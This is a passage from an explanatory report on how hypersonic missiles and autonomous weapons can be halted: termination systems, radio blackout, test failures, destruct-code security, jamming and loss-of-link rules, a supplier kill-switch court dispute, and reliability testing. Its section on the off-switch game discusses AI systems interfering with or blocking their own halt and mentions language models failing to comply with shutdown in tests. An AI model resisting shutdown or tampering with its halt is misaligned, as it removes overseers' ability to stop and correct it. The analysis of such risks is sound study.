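By then the impact point is moving sideways at about 1.8 km/s. It moves less than 400 metres during the 0.2-second check, but it would move 5 to 9 km if a person took three to five seconds instead. Planners who rely on a person therefore have to draw the line that much farther from anything they want to protect.

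The last step depends on ordinary software as well as on the rules. *CASS Operational Release Comparison*, by Cherry and Russett, describes an American safety program that runs inside a larger program. The larger program has to call the safety program at regular intervals, because even perfect rules have no effect if the calls stop. It also has to signal liftoff to the safety program, read its arm and destruct outputs, and act on them.

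Ranges guard against such failures with redundancy. The Range Commanders Council requires at least two independent sources of tracking data and a design in which no single failure can disable termination. A July 2011 test of an unarmed Minuteman missile in California shows why separate sources are needed. Officials destroyed the missile after it headed east over land instead of west over the Pacific. One of the officers involved recalled that two parts of its guidance indicated different directions of travel.

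Engineers must also decide in advance what happens when two computers disagree. In early prototypes, NASA engineers used a separate circuit to count the votes and treated a tie as a vote to terminate. If each computer has a one-in-1,000 chance of missing a real violation, and their errors are independent, both will miss it once in a million times. But if each also has a one-in-1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, the pair will destroy a healthy vehicle about twice in 1,000 flights. That tradeoff suits a test range, which loses only a test vehicle. An armed force that needed the strike to succeed might prefer to terminate only when both computers vote to do so.

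Engineers can protect against a computer freezing by making it send a steady pulse to a separate circuit, which terminates the flight if the pulse stops. This is the continuing consent described earlier, applied within a single vehicle.

### How hot gas blocks the radio signal

By the earlier line-of-sight formula, a ground antenna near sea level can't send commands to a glider at 30 km altitude once it is more than about 710 km away, so long flights need transmitters on ships, aircraft or satellites. A tumbling vehicle may also turn its antennas away from the transmitter. To allow for some signal loss, the range standard requires a signal at least 12 decibels stronger than the receiver needs, or about 16 times the power, in 95% of directions around the vehicle.

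At very high speeds, the air itself becomes an obstacle. The shock wave around the vehicle heats the air until molecules break apart and some lose electrons, which turns the gas into a *plasma*. The free electrons move in response to a radio wave, and if there are enough of them they reflect it. Waves cannot travel freely through the gas below its *plasma frequency*, which is

f = 8.98 √n

in hertz, where n is the number of free electrons per cubic metre. For a 420 MHz command link, n is (420,000,000/8.98)², or about 2 × 10¹⁵. The limit rises with the square of the frequency.

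| Link | Frequency | Electrons per cubic metre that cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Termination command | 0.42 GHz | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| GPS | 1.6 GHz | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Typical test telemetry | 2.3 GHz | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| X-band satellite link | 8.4 GHz | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ka-band satellite link | 32 GHz | 1 × 10¹⁹ |

The ordinary command link is therefore the first on this list to fail.

At Mach 5 to Mach 8, the air is usually too cool to produce enough electrons to block radio signals. Blackout generally becomes a concern somewhere above Mach 10. It is severe for spacecraft returning from orbit at 7 to 8 km/s, mostly between about 90 and 40 km up. Higher up, the air is too thin to supply enough electrons, and lower down the spacecraft has usually slowed. These limits are rough because a blunt nose produces more hot gas than a sharp one, and a heat shield that sheds traces of sodium or potassium adds electrons,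 since those metals ionise easily. Apollo crews lost contact for about three minutes, but a fast glider stays in the upper atmosphere for much longer, so its blackout could last longer.

Some of a signal below the plasma frequency still gets through a thin layer of plasma. If the gas has 10¹⁷ electrons per cubic metre, a 420 MHz signal loses about 26 decibels crossing 5 cm of it, which leaves less than a 300th of its power. This simplified calculation assumes an even layer and ignores collisions between particles. The range standard's 12-decibel margin would cover the loss through just over 2 cm.

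Engineers have several ways to reduce the loss:

- Put antennas towards the back or on the sheltered side of the vehicle, away from the nose and leading edges, where the gas is densest.
- Send the signal through a satellite above the vehicle. The Space Shuttle kept contact this way, through the thinner gas above and behind it.
- Use a higher frequency. An X-band link tolerates 400 times as many electrons as the command link, but the vehicle and the range would both need new equipment.
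- Cool the gas near the antenna. Gemini 3 sprayed water into the flow during its return in 1965 and received stronger signals, but a missile would have to carry the water.

A vehicle can avoid blackout even at extreme speed. DARPA said that its HTV-2 glider kept receiving GPS signals and maintained two-way communication at about 5.8 km/s on its first flight.

Autonomous termination does not need a command link, but it usually needs GPS, which the plasma can also block. The inertial unit keeps working without any signal. A constant acceleration error of 0.001 m/s² would put its position off by only 45 metres after five minutes. The greater danger is that the unit develops a fault when there is no other source to check it against. The range standard limits gaps in tracking to three seconds, far less than a long blackout might last.

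Some command receivers terminate the flight automatically if they lose the ground signal for a set time. When two such receivers are linked, both must detect a failure before either acts. But in a blackout longer than the set time, both would lose the signal at once, and the system would destroy a healthy vehicle. Engineers would have to set the timer longer than the expected blackout, and a vehicle that had gone off course could keep flying for that whole period.

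### Hypersonic test flights that ended early

Some hypersonic vehicles fail long before they reach hypersonic speed. NASA's X-43A, a small research aircraft, was meant to reach Mach 7 on the nose of a booster rocket dropped from a B-52. According to NASA, the aircraft and booster went out of control about eight seconds after the rocket ignited on the first flight, on 2 June 2001. SpaceNews reports that the forces on a control surface exceeded its strength 13.5 seconds after the drop, and that range safety destroyed the vehicle at 48.6 seconds.

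The safety officer may have had no reason to hurry during those 35 seconds, because the wreckage fell into the Pacific inside an area the Navy had cleared.

The Army's Advanced Hypersonic Weapon left much less time to react. On 25 August 2014, the range terminated the weapon's second test in Alaska less than four seconds into the launch, according to *Hypersonic weapon detonated after lift-off* (2014). AIN's *U.S. Army Terminates Second Flight of Hypersonic Weapon* (2014) reports that the glider and its booster exploded and fell back onto the launch site without injuring anyone. A cover meant to control the motor's temperature had interfered with the steering. The U.S. Army's *Launch vehicle support equipment causes test failure* (2015) reports that investigators found the safety officer had followed procedure correctly. People can therefore stop a missile within four seconds, at least when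 they are watching for exactly that failure and have clear rules.

Onboard computers ended both of DARPA's HTV-2 flights, which are the best public examples of stopping a glider at full speed. A rocket carried each glider to the edge of space, and the glider then flew over the Pacific at up to Mach 20. During the first flight, in April 2010, controllers lost telemetry after about nine minutes. The glider had exceeded its flight limits, and its safety system steered it into the ocean.

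Accounts of that ending differ. SpaceNews reported at the time that DARPA called it a "controlled descent", but its later article on the review said the glider was "automatically destroyed". The first description is probably more exact, since DARPA also reported that the second glider used its aerodynamic controls to descend. SpaceWar's *DARPA Concludes Review Of Falcon HTV-2 Flight Anomaly* calls the 2010 flight the first use of an autonomous termination system.

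On 11 August 2011, the second HTV-2 flew under control at Mach 20 for about three minutes, according to FlightGlobal. Then larger pieces of its skin peeled off than engineers had expected. According to SpaceRef, the gaps created shock waves that rolled the glider abruptly and with increasing severity until the safety system activated. The shocks began about nine minutes into the flight. DARPA said the system then made a controlled descent and splashdown, but Inside Defense (2012) wrote that the glider most likely broke up. Both accounts could be true if it broke up during the descent. At nearly 13,000 mph (5.8 km/s), the glider would have covered 17 to 29 km in the time a safety officer typically takes to decide.

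### Starship's 40 seconds

A safety system can issue the right command on time and still fail to end the flight promptly. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket went off course on its first full test flight from Texas, and its autonomous safety system issued a destruct command. The vehicle broke up only after an "unexpected delay", according to a letter from the FAA (2023), which licenses American commercial launches. O'Callaghan puts the delay at 40 seconds, while Fortune (2023) reports Elon Musk's figure of nearly a minute.

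SpaceX said that all the detonators fired as expected. Musk thought the explosive cord was too short to rupture the tanks quickly, and that thicker air lower down helped destroy the rocket. The sensing, the decision and the signal all worked, but the explosives did not destroy the rocket quickly enough.

Starship was over the sea and flying well below hypersonic speed. At Mach 5, a vehicle would travel another 68 km in 40 seconds. The FAA required SpaceX to complete 63 corrective actions, some of them on the safety system, before Starship could fly again. On the second flight, in November 2023, the system terminated the flight of a failing upper stage, and the stage broke up.

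A termination system needs one sensor to detect the fault and another to confirm that the termination command worked. If the vehicle is still intact one second after the command, the system could use a backup method, such as pushing the control surfaces to one side.

### Recent hypersonic tests

Manufacturers have begun fitting autonomous flight termination units to hypersonic test vehicles. General Atomics (2022) said its units performed as expected on two rockets launched from Virginia in October 2021 for the Army and Navy's hypersonic programmes. Another manufacturer, CAES, said its unit "performed flawlessly" on a hypersonic test platform (ASDNews, *Autonomous Flight Termination Unit Successfully Launched During Live Hypersonic Flight Test*, 2024). That flight was part of MACH-TB, a Pentagon programme for testing hypersonic parts more often, according to Microwaves & RF.

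Both reports come from companies that sell the units. If the flights went to plan, they show that the units survived the flight and did not destroy a working vehicle, but not that they would have stopped a faulty one.

Even less public information is available about the newest flights. The reusable Talon-A vehicle made hypersonic flights in December 2024 and March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Demonstrates Reusability of Hypersonic Test Vehicle* (2025). In March 2026, *Cassowary Vex Mission Success* (Bistarkey, 2026) reported that an air-breathing vehicle had cruised above Mach 5 in a test. It is unclear whether either vehicle could have terminated its own flight.

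### Ways to end a flight

The best way to stop a hypersonic vehicle in flight depends on what keeps it in the air. A solid-fuel motor has no throttle, so explosive charges have to split its casing and release the pressure that drives it. Under the range standard, the charges must not detonate the propellant, but they must break it into small pieces, because some propellants can explode when a large block hits the ground. For a glider, according to the standard, moving the control surfaces until the vehicle can no longer fly may be better than using explosives.

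| Ending | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive destruction | Solid-fuel boosters | Scatters debris over a long strip |
| Thrust cut-off | Liquid-fuelled rockets and air-breathing cruise missiles | The vehicle may glide on, or land with fuel aboard |
| Controlled dive | Gliders | Needs working controls and empty ground or sea below |
| Disarmed warhead | Armed weapons | The vehicle still hits something |

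Disarming the warhead helps less with a hypersonic vehicle than with a slow missile. At about Mach 9 (2.9 km/s), each kilogram of the vehicle carries as much kinetic energy as a kilogram of TNT releases, and at Mach 5 it carries about a third as much. A disarmed weapon that hit an apartment block at hypersonic speed could still kill many people, though probably fewer than one with a large explosive warhead.

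Breaking up the vehicle does not stop the pieces. Each starts with the vehicle's speed, and the air slows light, flat pieces much sooner than dense ones. In level flight, drag reduces a fragment's speed by 63% over a distance of

2β/ρ

where ρ is the density of the air and β is the fragment's mass divided by its frontal area and drag coefficient. At 30 km, ρ is about 0.018 kg/m³. A light skin panel with a β of 20 kg/m² loses that much speed in 2.2 km. A dense metal part with a β of 2,000 kg/m² would need 220 km, and reaches thicker air first.

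If the vehicle breaks up at 1,800 m/s and an altitude of 30 km, a light panel loses nearly all its forward speed within about 6 km. It then takes about 11 minutes to flutter down, and a steady 20 m/s wind would carry it another 14 km in that time. A dense part lands roughly 90 km ahead. Debris from one small vehicle could therefore fall along a strip longer than many countries' test ranges, and a faster vehicle would spread its debris farther.

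If a weapon is heading for the wrong target, someone would have to break it up at least 90 km away, or 50 seconds before it arrived, for its heaviest parts to fall short. Breaking it up later would still be better than letting it hit intact, but heavy pieces could land on the people the halt was meant to protect. A glider that still responds to its controls can turn towards empty ground instead, but explosives may be the only option for one that is out of control.

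### Do weapons in service carry this equipment?

The range standard covers vehicles that fly at American test ranges, but only if the range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a termination system. It does not require a weapon to keep the equipment in wartime. Its rules for vehicles returning through the atmosphere explicitly exclude warheads.

American nuclear missiles in service are generally understood to have no command destruct system, and crews install one for test launches. Hypersonic weapons may also go without one in service, since the receivers, batteries and charges take up space and add parts that can fail. In Naval Technology, the head of General Atomics' electromagnetic division described test flights as part of "inserting this technology into future hypersonic weapon systems". He may have meant termination units or hypersonic technology in general by "this technology",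 and he was promoting his company's products.

No public source establishes whether Dark Eagle or any other hypersonic weapon could be destroyed by its own side after a wartime launch. A successful termination during a test is not evidence that crews could destroy the same missile in war. Whether they should be able to depends partly on security, because an enemy might also find a way to send the destruct command.

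## Could the switch be blocked or misused?

If a weapon takes its halt command from outside, an enemy can *jam* the command by drowning the signal in noise, which prevents the weapon's owner from using it. An enemy can also *forge* the command by sending a false one that the weapon accepts, or steal the codes that authenticate real commands. The enemy could then use the command to destroy interceptors in flight during an attack. Armed forces publish little about how they protect such links. The fullest public debate concerns nuclear missiles, and most of the other examples here are illustrations.

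### When a remote halt is worth the risk

Let m be the chance of a mistaken launch in a given year, H the harm that the halt would avert, s the chance that an enemy uses the halt, and D the harm that follows from losing the defence. A remote halt reduces the expected harm if

mH > sD

Suppose ten ships with 300 people each carry interceptors that their crews can destroy in flight. Each year there is a 1% chance that one of the ships fires at an airliner with 300 people aboard, and the abort would arrive in time in half of such cases. H is then 150 lives, and mH is 1.5 lives a year. If an enemy with the code aborted the interceptors during an attack and 1,500 more people died as a result, the abort would be worth having only if the chance of that was below 0.1% a year (1.5/1,500). If the enemy could also jam half of the genuine aborts, the limit would fall to 0.05%.

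If each ship had its own code, a single theft could expose only one ship instead of the whole fleet, which would cut D to 150. But there would be ten codes to steal, so the expected loss would stay the same (10 × s × 150) if each were as easy to steal as the shared one.

The value of s is the hardest to estimate. Engineers can measure how often a part fails at random, but an enemy who had stolen a code would probably save it for the day of an attack, so years without misuse would be only weak evidence that the code was secure.

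### The case for destroying nuclear missiles after launch

As far as is publicly known, American nuclear missiles carry destruct devices only on test flights. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argued that missiles in service should have them too. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, cited a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which requires the owner of a nuclear weapon to "immediately make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it if an accident with it could start a war. He noted that the United States had no way to do this after launch.

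His system would work in five steps.

1. Sensors near the silos and infrared satellites detect the launch.
2. A control centre checks whether anyone authorised it. Only people entitled to order a launch may declare one unauthorised, but at lower levels different staff handle launching and destroying.
3. If nobody authorised the launch, the centre sends a destruct code through satellites. The code is a random number that matches one stored in the missile.
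4. The missile's warheads destroy themselves in space, far from both countries.
5. The centre gives the target country the missile's position and path, so that it can confirm the destruction.

Frankel rejected relying only on disarming the warhead, although this would be the cheapest method, because the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. A conventional explosion would be visible on radar, but the launching country could fake one. He therefore preferred a very small nuclear explosion in space, which satellites could detect by its X-rays. A cruise missile could instead turn towards the ocean, climb to where radars could see it and broadcast its change of course.

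He calculated that a satellite in geostationary orbit would need only about 12 watts to send 50 codes, six times each, over ten minutes. A hypersonic weapon might not fly for that long. The power needed rises in proportion to the data rate, so sending everything in ten seconds would take about 720 watts. Sending one code instead of 50 in that time would take about 14 watts. A satellite could therefore supply enough power, but a very fast glider might be unable to receive the signal through the plasma around it.

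### Objections and replies

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, refused the devices because it feared that the Soviets would find a way to destroy all its missiles in flight. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* attributes this explanation to the journalist Eric Schlosser. It also quotes Power, a SAC commander, warning that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon. In the formula, D was the entire missile force, so even a tiny s was too much.

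Frankel addressed guessing, interception and theft separately. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of success.

An eavesdropper could intercept the new code when the missile and the control centre replace an old one. Frankel proposed hiding the new code with a *one-time pad*, a random key that both ends already hold and use only once. The sender compares the code and the key digit by digit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. For example, the code 011010 and the key 110110 give 010011. The receiver applies the same rule to 010011 and the key to recover 011010. Without the key, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the code, because every possible code is equally consistent with the message.

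A spy could still steal codes from the people who hold them. Frankel suggested storing them in several places, or splitting each code so that a thief would have to rob two or more centres. But McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told him that a president would want to hear that there was "no risk". Frankel responded by proposing a second code, the *disable code*, that would permanently switch off the destruct device. The centre could send it once a president had irreversibly decided to launch, which would make a stolen destruct code useless.

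The disable code leaves missiles vulnerable in the case where a recall would be most valuable. Under *launch on warning*, a country fires its missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Frankel would leave the destruct device active on those missiles so that leaders could change their minds, but an enemy with stolen codes could destroy the missiles during that time.

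Critics also worried about credibility, since launch on warning deters an attack only if the enemy believes that leaders would do it with so little time to decide. Frankel thought a destruct device would make the threat more believable, because leaders would gain about 20 minutes to check the warning while their missiles flew. He acknowledged that a president might launch missiles as a bluff, but considered this unlikely given the previous 40 years of nuclear history. That is a weak reply, since the leaders of those years had no missiles they could destroy after launch. The target country would also see the missiles coming and could not count on their destruction, so it might fire back within the 20 minutes.

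Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that the device would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. These problems matter less than theft of the codes, because if the device wrongly destroyed one missile in 1,000, the force would lose 0.1% of its missiles, while someone with stolen codes could destroy many at once.

It is unclear whether anyone in government ever weighed these arguments properly. Frankel and others searched Air Force and contractors' archives and questioned former senior officials but found no official study, though a classified one may exist. The public evidence suggests that SAC's fear of sabotage decided the matter. The cost of satellites and modified warheads was probably another obstacle.

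Frankel's replies are convincing on guessing and interception but less so on espionage. The nuclear decision does not settle the question for conventional hypersonic weapons. D is much smaller for these weapons because losing some of them to a stolen code would not remove a country's nuclear deterrent. However, the harm from one mistaken launch is also much smaller.

### Locks that act before launch

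A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps a nuclear warhead from arming until someone enters the correct code, as War on the Rocks explains. The United States began fitting these locks to its nuclear weapons overseas in the 1960s so that possessing a weapon would not be enough to use it. According to Blair's *Loose Cannons* (2020), an American launch order contains authentication codes, which prove the order is genuine, and unlock codes.

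A stolen unlock code is less dangerous than a stolen destruct code, because the thief also needs the weapon to use it, whereas a destruct code can be used from a distance. A lock is also fail-safe against unauthorised use, because a missing code leaves the weapon unarmed. However, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off everyone who holds the codes, and no one can reverse a mistaken unlock after launch.

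In 1990 the US Navy's nuclear weapons still had no such locks and relied on procedures. The retired submarine commanders strongly opposed adding them. If forced to choose, they somewhat preferred the destruct device, which would not stop a commander from firing. Frankel noted that locks would be much cheaper.

A lock would suit a hypersonic strike weapon, because planners have time to obtain a code. The crew facing the low missile has only five seconds before launch, which is not enough time to request and enter one. Their commander would have to unlock the interceptors before any missile appeared, perhaps with a permission that expired at the end of each watch.

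### Protecting the command

A modern halt command can carry a *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The weapon needs to store only the public key, so an enemy who captured and dismantled it would not learn how to forge a command. In Frankel's scheme, by contrast, the missile contains the destruct code itself. The signature should also cover a number that the weapon accepts only once. Otherwise, an enemy could record a genuine halt command in one engagement and replay it in the next.

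Computers can check a signature in milliseconds, but a person typing a code would use up the few seconds available. Commanders therefore have to distribute the keys in advance and let the crew send a halt command with one action.

Sending the halt command over separate links makes it harder to jam. If an enemy has a 20% chance of blocking each of two links, independently, it has a 4% chance of blocking both. To get this benefit, the weapon should obey a valid command from either link. Requiring the command on both links would make forgery harder, but an enemy could then block the halt by jamming either one, and the chance of that would be 36%.

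*Anti-tamper* hardware protects a weapon that an enemy captures or a spy reaches in a depot. It may erase the weapon's cryptographic keys when someone opens the case. The Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. Its ethical principles for AI also require the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Designers must therefore provide an off switch and protect it from enemy interference.

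None of these protections helps if an enemy tricks the crew into sending a genuine halt. An attacker who imitates a friendly aircraft's radio reply does not need the codes, because the crew may choose to hold fire.

### Every loss-of-link rule has a weakness

A *loss-of-link rule* sets what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operators. An enemy who knows the rule can trigger it by jamming the link.

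| Rule | What an enemy gains by jamming | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Abort or hold fire | Stops the weapon without needing a code | Several channels and a short grace period |
| Continue | Prevents the owner from correcting a mistake | Strict limits on area, time and targets |
| Continue only with targets already approved | Protects new targets and prevents corrections to old ones | A short expiry time for each approval |
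| Circle and wait | Delays the weapon until it runs out of fuel | A time limit, then a safe landing or dive |

An unpowered glider cannot circle. Apart from that limit, the right safe state depends on what the weapon is protecting. Keeping that choice secret gives limited protection because an enemy can jam a few weapons and see what they do.

A rule that changes during the flight gives an enemy less to exploit. A strike weapon could abort if it lost contact early and continue if it lost contact near the target, where jamming is likely to be strongest. But a jammer at sea level beside the target has a line of sight to a glider 710 km away if the glider is at an altitude of about 30 km. At 1,800 m/s, the glider would cover that distance in about six and a half minutes. If the rule switched to "continue" two minutes before arrival, a powerful enough jammer could still force an abort in the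 first four and a half minutes. An antenna facing a satellite overhead would pick up much less of the jamming.

A receiver can often tell jamming from a broken transmitter because jamming raises the level of radio noise. In wartime, jamming is evidence that an attack is coming, so a defence might reasonably keep firing when someone jams its link but hold fire when the link goes quiet. But an enemy who wanted the defence to shoot down an airliner could then jam the link as one flew past.

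### Can the supplier switch it off?

Companies that write military software also update it and may restrict its use. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company, went to court partly over whether this gave Anthropic an off switch. The case concerned Claude, a general-purpose language model that defence and intelligence agencies used, not missile software.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

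Emil Michael, the Pentagon's official in the negotiations, had written the day before that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during military operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He also said that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Another official said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*.

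Anthropic replied that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. It also could not see what users asked the model and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. A deployed model stays the same until the Pentagon installs a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test first. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" of any kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic understood that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but he said some uses went beyond what the technology could do safely.

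The Pentagon then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk that the company could tamper with a future version.

Two courts then ruled on separate designations under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and ruled against the government. It added that many software vendors could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, under a broader law that does not require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply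 Label* (2026), the majority responded to the company's point about a kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". The dissenting judge wrote that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

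The courts disagreed about the law much more than about the technology. A supplier with no remote switch can still restrict a system through its contract, by ending support, or by training the next version to refuse certain tasks. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The court saw no evidence that anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously.

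A military customer can avoid sudden changes by keeping a version of the software it has tested, but that version may fall behind new threats. The customer should therefore test every update before installing it. Weapon software should also run and halt without contacting its supplier. If the supplier held a remote switch, anyone who broke into the company might be able to use the switch.

### Would an AI allow people to switch it off?

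An AI that can plan might in principle interfere with its own off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the incentives in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can act at once and bypass human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person decides whether to allow the action or switch the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, which the robot does not know for certain, and let being off have a value of zero. If the person knows U and always chooses correctly, the expected values are

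acting: E[U]

switching itself off: 0

waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. Waiting is never worse than the other choices, because the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either. A robot that shares the person's goals therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone as long as it is uncertain about its own judgement.

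Suppose a shot is worth 10 if the target is hostile and −20 if it is an airliner, and the AI is 70% sure the target is hostile. Shooting immediately is worth 1 on average (7 − 6), while waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth 7. If the person decides wrongly a fraction ε of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 13ε, which is better than shooting immediately as long as ε is below 46%. If the AI is 99% sure, waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than 2% of the time. At that confidence, even if the person is never wrong, shooting immediately is better if the delay would lose 3% of justified shots. The AI therefore has the least incentive to wait when it is confident and has little time, and its confidence may be misplaced.

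Later work relaxed the model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of robot beliefs and human error, and says the original assumptions about these are typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers incomplete information. A person who sees less than the AI may stop a justified shot even when reasoning perfectly, which again makes waiting for that person's decision less valuable.

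The result applies only to an AI that pursues people's interests but is uncertain what they are. It does not cover ordinary fire-control software, which has no preferences about being switched off, or a learner with a fixed goal. Roesler's simulated glider, for example, earns its reward by getting closer to the target, so a halt would only reduce its reward. If such a learner could affect its own halt signal during training, it might learn to block the signal. Some language models have failed to comply with shutdown in tests.

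### Keep the halt outside the system

Like a stop control on a console, an AI's halt must not run through the system it halts. Otherwise, one fault in the AI can both cause a mistaken engagement and prevent the halt from stopping it. Suppose a halt that runs through the fire-control computer works 99% of the time when the computer is healthy and never when it is faulty. If a faulty computer causes four out of five mistaken engagements, the halt will stop only about 20% of all mistaken engagements (0.2 × 0.99).

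An independent halt needs its own receiver, power supply and connection to the firing circuit or control surfaces, and the AI must have no way to change any of them. The Aegis fire-inhibit key has this separation on a ship. On a missile, the separate receiver would give an enemy another way to attack the system, so it would need its own signed commands and anti-tamper protection. The halt should also be simple enough for engineers to verify, like a runtime monitor.

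## How is a stop function tested?

A few successful trials cannot establish that a halt works 99.9% of the time. Suppose a stop function has reliability R, meaning that it works in a fraction R of independent trials. It then works n times in a row with probability Rⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the reliability is at least R, engineers need a run of successes so long that a less reliable system would have less than a 5% chance of matching it:

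Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln R

| Reliability to establish | Trials needed with no failures | Time at one flight a week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 7 months |
| 95% | 59 | 14 months |
| 99% | 299 | 6 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 58 years |

If one trial failed, the number of trials needed to show 99.9% reliability would rise to about 4,740. A system also has to be much more reliable than 99.9% to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it could fail no more than about once in 28,000 trials.

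Hypersonic flights are far too rare and expensive to establish a stop function's reliability through repeated trials, especially when a successful trial destroys the vehicle. Both HTV-2 gliders ended their own flights, but two successes in two attempts establish with 95% confidence only that the function works at least 22% of the time. The safety pilots on the AI-flown X-62A never had to take over in 21 flights, which establishes with the same confidence only that at least 87% of such flights would need no takeover.

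### How test ranges reach 99.9%

American test ranges require flight termination systems to have a predicted reliability of at least 99.9%, with 95% confidence. Under the Range Commanders Council standard, builders meet this requirement by following its design rules, testing the components and testing the whole system before flight. Builders do not have to demonstrate this reliability over thousands of flights.

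Redundancy makes such a prediction plausible. Suppose a termination system has two identical chains of receiver, battery and explosives, and either chain can end the flight. If each works 97% of the time and they fail independently, at least one works 99.91% of the time (1 − 0.03²). Engineers can establish the 97% figure by testing one chain 99 times, instead of testing the pair 2,995 times. But if one flight in 500 has a fault that disables both chains, such as a fire, the pair's reliability falls to about 99.7%.

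The standard therefore has rules to keep the chains from failing together. Each chain needs its own power source, cables and connectors. Builders should mount the chains as far apart as they can, for example on opposite sides of the vehicle, and, where possible, facing in different directions.

In *qualification tests*, engineers expose sample components to worse heat, vibration and shock than they expect in flight, to find out whether the design is strong enough. In *acceptance tests*, they look for manufacturing defects in the components that will fly. Firing a detonator destroys it, so engineers test-fire samples from the same production lot instead.

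Engineers then have to analyze what the component results mean for the whole system. A US rule for commercial launches, since replaced by the FAA, also required 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The analysis had to account for storage, transport, handling and maintenance, as well as the connections between the termination system and the rocket. Those connections matter because the system can fail even when every part works. For example, testing Starship's detonators one at a time would not have revealed that the rocket would take about 40 seconds to break up.

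### Hazard analysis

Safety analysis of an autonomous weapon has to begin before there is anything to test. The Department of Defense directive requires designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the department's standard for system safety. Analysts list the hazards and rate each by severity and probability. A hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic". If analysts expect it to happen occasionally, the risk is high, and a senior official must accept that risk before the work can continue. The standard also ranks remedies, with removing the hazard from the design first and procedures and training last.

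Analysts can rarely estimate how often software will fail, so under MIL-STD-882E they rate how much control it has instead. The highest category is for software that controls dangerous hardware when nothing can intervene in time to prevent an accident. If such software could kill someone, engineers must analyse its requirements, design and code, and test it in depth. A supervisor who cannot react within a 13-second engagement should not lower the software's category, but a fast, independent monitor might.

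A hazard analysis costs little compared with an accident, but it covers only the hazards that someone thinks of. The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 had launchers that could be on standby or ready and a computer that could be in semiautomatic or automatic mode, which made four combinations. An analyst who asked what the battery would do in each combination if a false track appeared could have found the one in which it would fire without a further order.

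### Proof and simulation

Engineers can test a very simple monitor on every possible combination of inputs. Suppose it allows a shot only if the six conditions in the earlier doctrine statement hold, the computer has requested the shot and nobody has given a hold-fire order. These eight yes-or-no inputs have 256 combinations, which a computer can check in an instant. If the monitor instead reads three 16-digit binary numbers, there are about 280 trillion combinations (2⁴⁸), and checking a million a second would take about nine years.

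*Formal proof* avoids that search by using logic to show that no input can produce a forbidden output. *Model checking*, a related method, explores every state that a model of the program can reach. Under the range standard, model checking counts as evidence that several tasks sharing a computer will behave predictably.

A proof covers inputs that nobody would think to try, which no number of trials can guarantee. However, a proof shows only that the program meets its written requirements. A monitor proven never to allow a shot at a target above 100 metres would still allow one at an airliner at 10,000 metres if the radar reported its height as 50 metres. The proof also usually assumes that the processor runs the program correctly and on time.

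Engineers can also test the processor by connecting the real fire-control computer to a simulator that sends it artificial radar data, called *hardware-in-the-loop* simulation. They can then measure whether a halt reaches the firing circuit within the half second assumed earlier. At 13 seconds each, 2,995 engagements with the low missile would take less than 11 hours.

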